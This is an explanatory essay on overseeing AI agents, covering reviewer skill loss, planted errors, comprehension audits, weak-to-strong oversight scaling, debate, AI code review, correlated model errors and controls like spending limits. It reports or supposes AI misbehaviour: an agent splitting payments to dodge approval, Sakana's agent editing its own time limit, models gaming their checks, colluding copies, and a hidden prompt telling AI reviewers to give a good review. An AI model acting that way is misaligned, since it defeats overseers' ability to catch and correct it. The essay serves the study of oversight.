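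Some staff at AI companies say openly that they have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are anecdotes, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support an argument, but both men were describing their own workplace.

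Reviewers who go along with an AI system will usually be right, but they will also accept its mistakes. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment on reading medical scans. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI suggested it, but only 19.8% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one.

### How one laboratory checks its agents

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents do ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its averages were within the accepted range, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. But when the researchers looked at the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, to represent the whole group.

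In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher began with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so something is wrong if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition. The graph takes seconds to read, but it may not show subtler problems. For example, if the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

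Both checks depend on knowing how flies walk and how the laboratory calculates averages. People mostly learn this by analyzing flies, so someone who has only approved agents' analyses might not know what to look for. Reading everything the agents write is rarely a practical alternative. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

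These researchers were unusually attentive because finding the agents' failures was their job. A biologist with a deadline would probably have accepted the fly averages. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. Their argument agrees with the contracting model, but they did not measure the effect.

### Practice without the agent

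The most direct way to preserve skill is to keep people doing some of the work. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period each shift, or training them on a simulator if that wasn't possible. The factory's manager could likewise prepare a few invoices by hand every week. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She added that the most successful automated systems might need the most money spent on training, because they give operators the least practice.

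It isn't clear how much practice is enough. *The Institutional Window* uses a model in which the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant is

h = γ/(φ·π + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, γ is how fast skill erodes and φ is how fast people learn. If φ and γ are equal, people have to work 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, the model's answer is more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the benefit of having the AI.

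This result depends on the assumption that people learn more from diagnosing a failure than from checking a correct answer. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. Bainbridge's short period in each shift is very far from nine cases in ten, and neither figure comes from a trial with reviewers of AI agents.

A company would also have to make sure that nobody used AI during the practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, after stricter warnings. The participants were anonymous online workers. Employees might be more honest, but an employee with a full queue of invoices has a similar reason to cheat.

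### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose keeping reviewers attentive with "sentinel tasks", in which the employer deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer can't tell these from ordinary tasks, so they have a reason to check every task.

In the factory example, suppose 5% of the invoices the manager sees contain a planted error, and a check costs the manager $2 of effort and catches half of the errors. Checking is then worthwhile for the manager if the company pays $80 for each planted error caught. These payments average $2 per invoice, whether the agent's own error rate is 1% or 0.1%. The company also finds out which reviewers are approving everything.

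But if the agent's error rate is 0.1%, the manager will see about 50 planted errors for every real one. The factory also has to make sure that planted errors the manager misses don't get paid. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which operators did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Her objection is weaker here because a reviewer is supposed to be somewhat distrustful, but the factory gains little from the agent if the manager redoes every invoice.

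Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, with simulated reviewers who responded to bonuses as the model predicts. Real reviewers might learn to recognize the planted errors, or become good at finding only those. Yin and colleagues suggest making the planted errors realistic by reusing the AI's past mistakes. But the company can only reuse mistakes that somebody caught, so this does little to prepare reviewers for the kinds of mistakes that everyone has missed.

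### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies that use AI in their own research, to test whether people understand the work they have approved. Expert auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The staff responsible must explain at short notice what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail.

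The meeting is similar to a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyze the work or produce answers. Someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important part, but no one person has to know everything. The team doesn't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, because staff could have studied it afterward.

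If the team fails, it stops developing that work, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

As with planted errors, the pressure to pay attention doesn't fall as the agent's errors become rarer. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and co-authors in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output. But Bodkin and colleagues want to protect individuals from any punishment for failing, partly to give them less reason to cheat. The incentive therefore depends on how much the team minds a delayed release.

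Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if teams lack adequate understanding of 25% of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Both figures assume that auditors recognize every failure of understanding. If they recognize only half, the 25% case requires 35 audits instead of 17.

The auditors therefore need to be experts, and Bodkin and colleagues want them to be as qualified as specialists in the field. That may be possible while many people still have experience doing research by hand. If the whole profession stops reading code, the auditors will eventually have no more practice at it than the people they test.

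Nobody has yet tried the proposal in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature. No one has shown that teams who pass would catch more faults, and someone can explain a design well and still overlook a mistake in it. Bodkin and colleagues want to start with a pilot at a leading AI company, without any binding commitment to restrict development or use. The pilot could show whether auditors grade understanding consistently, but not whether a company racing its competitors would hold back a release because its staff couldn't explain it.

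## Whether AI checkers can restore the balance

When an organization doubts an expert's work, it usually brings in another expert. A hospital, for example, asks a second surgeon to look at the scans. This is harder with an AI agent. There may be no person who can match its understanding, speed and volume of work at once, so a checker of equal ability may have to be another AI system.

An AI checker can probably close the volume gap. In a recent experiment on short programming problems, an AI reviewer added 12 to 25 cents and about 30 to 75 seconds per problem. At 25 cents each, a company could review 6,200 changes a month for $1,550, whereas people who spent half an hour on each would need 3,100 hours. Changes to a large codebase take more work to review than short problems, but AI review could cost much more than this and still be cheaper than human review. AI review also shortens the response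 time, though even a one-minute check still has to happen before the money moves.

The comprehension gap is harder to close. A company whose agent runs on the most capable model available could check it with a weaker model, perhaps an older one that people have had longer to test, but there would still be a gap between the two AI systems. The company could instead use an equally capable checker, which would have to be another copy of the same model or a competitor's model, but that checker may make the same mistakes as the agent. Either way, somebody has to evaluate the judgment of a second AI system.

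### A weaker AI system checking a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a weaker AI system would succeed in overseeing a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between two players. The system under oversight, which they call the Houdini, tries to get away with something, and the overseer, or Guard, tries to prevent it. They had many models play both roles against one another and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

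p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

| Houdini's lead in rating points | Calculation | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(1 + 1) | 50% |
| 200 | 1/(1 + 3.16) | 24% |
| 400 | 1/(1 + 10) | 9% |

Each further 400 points divides the Guard's odds by ten. A Guard with a 9% chance of winning each game can still be useful, because an agent that had to get past it 30 times would have about a 94% chance of losing at least once. But this assumes that the 30 games are independent, and repetition doesn't help the Guard if the agent needs to win only once.

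These ratings measure skill at one particular game, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to link them to general ability. They assume that the link has three parts. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a player can't play the game at all, as a toddler can't play chess. Above a higher level, g₂, further ability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always tie. Between the two levels, skill at the game rises in a straight line:

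E(g) = E₁ + α·(g − g₁)

Here E₁ is the rating of a player who can't play, and the slope α measures how much general ability helps. With a slope of 0.5, 400 more points of general ability add 200 points in the game. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

A company could also try to cover a large gap in several steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. If n checks cover a gap of 400 points, each has to cover only 400/n points, but all of them must succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply.

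If a task favors neither side and every slope is 1, a single Guard 400 points below the Houdini wins 9% of the time. With one model in between, each check succeeds 24% of the time and the whole chain 6%, so the extra step lowers the chance of success. If the task instead gives the Guard a 400-point head start, a single check succeeds 50% of the time. With two checks, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With three, the chain succeeds 56% of the time. A chain therefore helps when the task already favors the checker, but only up to a certain number of checks.

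Engels and colleagues fitted the straight lines for four games and calculated the best achievable success rate across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group has a hidden role | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
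| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | Houdinis improve a lot, Guards hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI contained in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis mostly don't | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in a debate does barely better than chance. Debate looks far better than the other games because a judge who flips a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others.

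Which side gains more from general ability depends on the task. In the debates, greater ability made judges better at seeing who was right but did not make debaters better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, the Guards started with an advantage, but the Houdinis gained much more from being stronger. That gain is less alarming because it came mostly from writing code that worked. When the code worked, stronger Houdinis' backdoors were no harder to detect.

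The third part of the curve may matter most for an organization. Comparing a ledger with a bank statement is a bit like tic-tac-toe. Once the checker can match the numbers, being cleverer doesn't help the worker unless it can change the statement.

The percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a real company. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from the fitted lines rather than by running the chains, and they assumed that the checks were independent and that no participant had reached the plateau. The planted faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to a person, and in the wargame, a third AI system narrated the story and decided who had won. The models were also playing assigned roles, and a chatbot's popularity with voters is an imperfect measure of its ability. The general findings are more believable, namely that oversight usually gets harder as the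 gap grows and that some tasks favor the checker much more than others.

### Debate and AI critics

In 2018, Irving and co-authors proposed debate as an oversight method. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. The debater opposing a wrong answer has a reason to point out its flaw, so the judge doesn't have to find it.

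Early results on debate were mixed, according to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but some of that benefit probably came from the debaters quoting the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer without one. This second case is closer to that of a reviewer, who can usually see the work but may not understand it.

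Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Non-experts chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When they instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is consistent with earlier experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), where judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and became less accurate as a result.

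People benefit from hearing both sides, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. Palod and colleagues found similar results when they showed people arguments for and against an AI answer.

A company that wants to examine every invoice can't use human judges, and debate was less reliable with AI judges than with humans. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not do significantly better after debates. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when the judges on a panel were alike, but gave up wrong answers more often when the panel combined different models.

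*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) partly explains when debate works. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges the solution. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's score was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions.

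In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly just summarized the critic's objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. If a critic tells the factory's manager that a tax rule covers only domestic goods, the manager can look up the rule, which is much easier than finding the error unaided. The critic doesn't help if it knows no more about tax than the manager does, or if nobody looks up the rule.

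A single critique provided most of the benefit of the full version, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advisers.

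Debate could also help earlier, during training. Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained on human approval can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than models given standard training on AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

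### AI code review in use

Software companies, including the one that He and colleagues studied, have already adopted AI checkers on a large scale. OpenAI has an AI system review every internal pull request (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*).

They designed the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some real faults, because they expected developers to ignore a tool that interrupted them too often. A comment is worth making if this is positive:

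P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an AI reviewer sees a 10% chance that a piece of code has a bug. Checking it takes $10 worth of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another $20 in lost trust. If the bug would do $100 of damage, the expected value of commenting is $10 − $10 − $18, or −$18, so the reviewer should not comment. If the bug would do $10,000 of damage, the expected value is $972. A reviewer following this formula will therefore report an unlikely disaster, provided it recognizes how much damage the bug would do. When it makes no comment, it may still have found possible bugs that were not worth reporting.

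The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes entirely by itself. Developers change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. These are good signs that the reviewer is useful, although they come from the company that makes it. They don't measure its detection rate, because nobody knows how many faulty changes received no comment.

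Checking code can also take less computing power than writing it. An AI reviewer found a large share of the serious problems in a test set while using a small fraction of the writer's computing power. But the set contained only problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test couldn't measure how many problems both reviewers would miss. When the reviewer was given less computing power, its performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

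Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model might learn to game its own checks, partly by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in AI-written and human-written code. So far the rates are similar. But this comparison can miss blind spots that the writer and reviewer share, because the reviewer won't comment on those problems and its other comments can be just as useful as before. A dishonest agent may also be able to evade a monitor on purpose.

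Developers have started to rely on the tool. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that some people could come to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe to deploy. She also described several occasions when she thought a review comment on her own code was wrong and realized only after an hour of investigation that it was right. If an experienced engineer needs an hour to evaluate one comment on her own code, busy engineers will sometimes dismiss correct warnings.

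AI review looks much less successful in open-source projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compared AI-written pull requests that reviewers had commented on without making a formal decision. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI tools had reviewed, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. They abandoned 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second.

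Chowdhury and Ferdous suspected that the AI tools were producing too much noise. They looked at the 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and counted the comments that raised a substantive issue, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments raised such an issue.

That may be part of the explanation, but they did not do the same count for merged pull requests, so the noise might have been just as bad there. People may also have ignored some of these changes because they didn't want them, which would explain both the lack of human review and the abandonment. A low merge rate isn't necessarily bad, since a good reviewer should stop some changes. The comparison does show that these tools were not replacing human reviewers in a way that got work finished.

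### How often AI reviewers are right

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested AI reviewers directly on code known to be right or wrong. The study collected 1,090 faulty pieces of code that AI agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct solution to the same task by the same model. Tests that the agents couldn't see had established which solutions were correct. Ten current models then reviewed the code without knowing who had written it.

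The ten models' judgments were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the faulty code. The other three were strict, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. None could reliably tell the two versions apart, and even the best model accepted the correct version and rejected the faulty one in only 19% of pairs.

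These faults were unusually hard to find because the agent that wrote the code had missed them, usually after running its own tests. An AI reviewer would probably do better on a random sample of bugs. But if the worker fixes the faults it can recognize, the ones that reach the reviewer will tend to be similarly hard to find.

AI reviewers can do much better when they are told what kind of fault to look for. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code specifically for security problems and recognized 70 of 89 pieces that the researchers had proved to be vulnerable. All 89 were vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the models would flag safe code. The same models had written the vulnerable code, which suggests that they did not always apply their knowledge of security when writing it, and that asking a model to check its own work can help.

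The relative ability of the writer and the reviewer also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming problems, and a reviewer that could not run the code then corrected the solution or left it unchanged.

| Writer | Solutions correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
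|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the stronger writer on these problems, and it improved GPT-5.5's solutions a lot. When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 wrong ones and spoiled 13 correct ones. A weaker checker that can overrule a stronger worker can therefore do more harm than good. If the factory's manager changes invoices that the agent got right, the company would be better off with a manager who can only ask questions.

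Having Claude check GPT-5.5's work was also slightly less accurate than having Claude do the work itself, and cost about twice as much (44 cents per problem against 23). A company that only wants the most correct answers may therefore give the work to its best model. The only equally good checker would then be another copy of that model, which added nothing in this experiment.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

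Suppose two checkers examine every invoice and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of the faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% still get past both, and the factory has paid for a second checker that catches nothing extra.

AI checkers probably miss some of the same faults and miss others independently. Suppose every checker misses the same 5% of faults, perhaps because every model has learned the same outdated tax rule, and each misses about 5.3% of the rest at random. Each checker then misses about 10% of all faults.

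| Number of checkers | Missed if independent | Missed if 5% of faults are invisible to all | Missed if all blind spots are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, the second checker catches nearly half of the faults the first one missed, and the third adds almost nothing. A company that assumed the checkers were independent would expect the three together to miss one fault in 1,000, but they would miss one in 20.

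Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far AI models share mistakes. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree in this sense when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The measure k is 0 when the errors overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 when the models are always right and wrong together. The two checkers in the middle column would agree in about 90.5% of cases, which gives a k of about 0.47. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including the probability each model gave to each answer.

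One study compared the mistakes 130 models made on multiple-choice questions, matching each model with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is evidence against the hope that two capable models from different companies will check each other as independently as two people from different firms.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was less accurate than the Llama model (41% against 51%). Auditors may have made a similar mistake when they went easier on executives who had once been auditors.

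*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors matter for checking because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the worker will mark it as correct.

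Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and neither shows why the errors converge. More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse because the models that were wrong tended to agree with one another.

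Some pairs of models are much more independent than others, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, as a share of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Among four pairs given as examples, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. A company could therefore choose a checker partly by measuring how much its errors overlap with the worker's, instead of assuming that a different brand is enough.

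Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song is the only author, the study is small and some of the records are incomplete, so this is weak evidence for mixing models.

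*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that enough AI reviewers could replace human code inspection entirely. It recommends running several independent agents, possibly on different models, and approving a change only if they all agree. It acknowledges that a writer and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. Requiring agreement also increases false alarms. If each of five reviewers independently objects to 10% of good changes, 41% of good changes will get at least one objection. Someone then has to decide which objections are right, and if that person can't follow the code, the company needs another checker.

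A company could find out how well its checkers work together by planting errors and counting how many get past all of them. Testing each checker separately isn't enough, because the separate results are the same in every column of the table above. As with human reviewers, though, planted errors can't test for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion, such as running tests, avoid much of this problem. Cuadron and Gupta also gave the ten models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. Without feedback, the models completed 51% of the chains on average. This rose to 59% when the researchers told the models each time their code failed the hidden tests and let them attempt one repair. The message didn't say what was wrong, and whoever sent it didn't need to understand the code. The improvement was modest because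 more than half of the mistakes remained after the repair attempt. But after a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened.

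## Controls that work without an equally capable checker

Test results are useful even to someone who can't read the code, and several of the factory's ordinary controls have the same advantage. For example, the employee who matches the ledger against the bank statement doesn't have to know what a pump is for. These controls work even when the checker is much less capable than the worker, but each depends on something else that AI agents may undermine.

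### Preventing an action and reviewing it

Accountants call all of these arrangements controls. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that operate before or during the work and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that mostly review the work afterwards or set policy for it. By these definitions, software that blocks any payment above $50,000 is control, and the monthly reconciliation is oversight.

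The difference matters most when the agent is fast. A software block works at the agent's speed, but reconciliation finds a wrong payment after the money has gone, so its value depends on whether the factory can get the money back. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies the share of cases it covers, the share of failures it detects and the share of detected failures it corrects. If the reconciliation covers every payment, the employee notices 95% of the wrong ones and the bank recovers 60% of that money, the factory gets back 57% of the money wrongly paid. If the employee notices the same share but the agent made the payments weeks ago and the bank can recover only 10%, the factory gets back 9.5%.

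Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. An alert about a strange payment is useless if the person who receives it cannot stop the payment. Manheim and Homewood add that further review can make up for a reviewer's carelessness, but not for a lack of understanding.

### Records the worker cannot alter

An independent record is a useful check only if the worker can't alter it, either at its source or on the way to the checker. Madoff's examiners got the depository's records from Madoff himself. The factory would make the same mistake if its agent downloaded the bank statement and saved it in a folder for the employee. The bank should send the statement directly to the employee.

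The same applies to logs of the agent's actions. A separate system should write them, and the agent's login should not let it change them. Sakana AI's research agent tried to edit the time limit on its own experiments, so it isn't safe to assume an agent will leave such files alone.

An independent record also covers only what its source knows. The bank statement shows that the factory paid $40,000 into a certain account, but not whether the account was the supplier's. If the agent enters the same wrong account in the ledger, the ledger and the statement will match. The factory can catch this by asking the supplier for a list of unpaid bills, and it can catch payments for missing pumps by checking the warehouse's own count of deliveries. But nobody outside the factory keeps a record of which tax rule the agent should have applied, so comparing records can't show whether it applied the right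 one.

Reconciliation reduces the volume gap but doesn't quite remove it, because somebody still has to investigate the mismatches. Software can match 120,000 payments a year almost as easily as 12,000, but if 1% fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a bank holiday, the number to investigate rises from 120 to 1,200.

### Limits set in advance

Access and spending limits, like brokers' automated trading limits, don't require anyone to judge an action when it happens. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a fuel injection pump, which acts too quickly for a person to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance.

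Relying on limits means that the designer, instead of the checker, has to understand enough to foresee the harmful action. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits can be sufficient without human oversight only if the designers have formally described all the relevant systems and the situations in which the limits must apply. Engineers can describe a fuel pump this way, but nobody has done so for an accounts department.

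If a manager must approve every payment above $10,000, an agent could avoid approval by paying a $40,000 bill in five installments of $8,000, perhaps to avoid the delay. A designer who thought of this would also cap the weekly total for each supplier. But a more capable agent may find a workaround the designer didn't think of, so a limit that needs no checker can still fail because of a comprehension gap.

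The designer can reduce the need for foresight by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else. An agent that can pay only the 300 suppliers on an approved list can't pay a stranger, even one nobody had considered. A cap also limits losses from causes that nobody foresaw. If the agent can release at most $50,000 an hour and someone inspects the account every eight hours, the factory can lose no more than $400,000 in payments between inspections.

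Limits can also become outdated when the job changes. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This depends on someone noticing, which may not happen once the operator uses the car for deliveries with nobody inside. Similarly, a factory that lets its invoice agent start negotiating with suppliers should assume the old limits are incomplete.

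### Splitting a task between copies of one model

Segregation of duties can work even when the second party is much less capable than the first. The person who releases a payment may only have to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, to confirm the bank account. The control fails if both parties make the same mistake or collude.

Suppose the factory gives both jobs to copies of one AI model, each with its own login. The duties are still formally separate, but a fake invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the other. Even models from different companies share many errors, and copies of the same model have more in common than those models do.

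Deliberate collusion may also be easier for copies. A clerk who wants an accomplice has to approach a colleague who might report the request, and this risk probably deters a lot of fraud. Two copies with the same inclinations may not need to persuade each other. This is speculative, but agents have already cooperated in ways their developer did not intend, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

A worker can also influence an AI checker through the work itself. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with a hidden instruction in one of its figures, telling AI reviewers to give a "balanced but ultimately good review". The text was tiny and the same color as the graph, so a human reader would hardly notice it. An agent could put a similar message in an invoice description, and separate logins would not stop the approving agent from reading it.

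Separate logins still help in some cases. If one copy misreads a blurred digit, another copy working from a cleaner document may get it right. A thief who steals one login also controls only half of the process. But the factory would usually do better to give the final release to a person, a fixed rule or the bank. Each of these may be less capable than the agent, but is less likely than a second copy to fail in the same way at the same time.

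### Complaints from people who are harmed

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's activities for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and seek a remedy, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarm oversight, and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect.

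The factory's sampling audit is an example of police-patrol oversight, and a supplier phoning about an unpaid bill is an example of fire-alarm oversight. The supplier can spot the problem without understanding the factory's accounts. Complaints also keep up fairly well as volume grows, because each supplier watches only its own bills and more suppliers means more people watching. In ACFE's survey, tips from customers and suppliers exposed roughly 14% of the frauds, nearly as many as internal audit did.

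This depends on somebody seeing the harm and having a reason to report it. A supplier will complain if the agent pays too little, but may keep quiet if it pays twice. If the agent overcharges 100,000 customers by five cents each, the factory wrongly takes $5,000 and probably nobody notices. A dishonest agent could choose harms that nobody is likely to report. A company that trains its agents to minimize complaints might get the same result by accident, because an agent can reduce complaints by making its mistakes harder to see.

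The complaint also has to reach someone who can judge it and act on it, which Harry Markopolos's complaints about Madoff did not.

A complaint usually comes after some damage has been done. Manheim and Homewood think oversight after the fact is still worth having, because it gives managers a reason to reduce risks, helps prevent repeats and warns other companies. They see this as a strong argument against letting companies keep accidents secret.

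### Mandatory leave

Mandatory leave is different because the stand-in has to be able to do the job. When a clerk is away for two weeks, the stand-in may notice that a supplier has no telephone number, or that an account needs an odd adjustment every Friday. They would probably miss both if they couldn't follow the clerk's work, and would have no time to look if they couldn't keep up with it.

No person could stand in for an agent that makes 10,000 payments a month. A copy of the agent could, but it would probably repeat the agent's mistakes. The factory could use another company's model, but it would then be relying on an AI checker again.

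Even without a competent stand-in, switching the agent off for two weeks would stop it from covering anything up during that time, and some of its errors might then surface as complaints or mismatched records. It would also give the staff some practice. But a factory can do this only if it can manage without the agent for that long, and many companies will probably adopt agents for work they no longer have the staff to do.

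### Whether checking is easier than doing

People who are optimistic about weaker checkers often argue that checking work is easier than doing it. This is clearly true of a sudoku. A hard one may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the answer in a few minutes, however much cleverer the solver is. The checker only has to make sure that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that nobody has changed the starting numbers.

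The sudoku is easy to check because its rules completely define a correct answer and everything the checker needs is on the page. Neither is true of a strategy memo. If an agent recommends that the factory buy a competitor, a director can check the arithmetic and perhaps spot a missing cost, but to judge the recommendation, the director has to predict how the market will develop, which is most of the work of writing the memo. The result may take years to appear, and even then nobody will know what would have happened without the purchase.

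Software is somewhere in between. A test can quickly show that a function adds up an invoice correctly, but some faults in a large codebase appear only when another part of the system changes. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can meaningfully oversee an AI system's changes to complex software in real time, because even the developers often don't understand what a change will affect.

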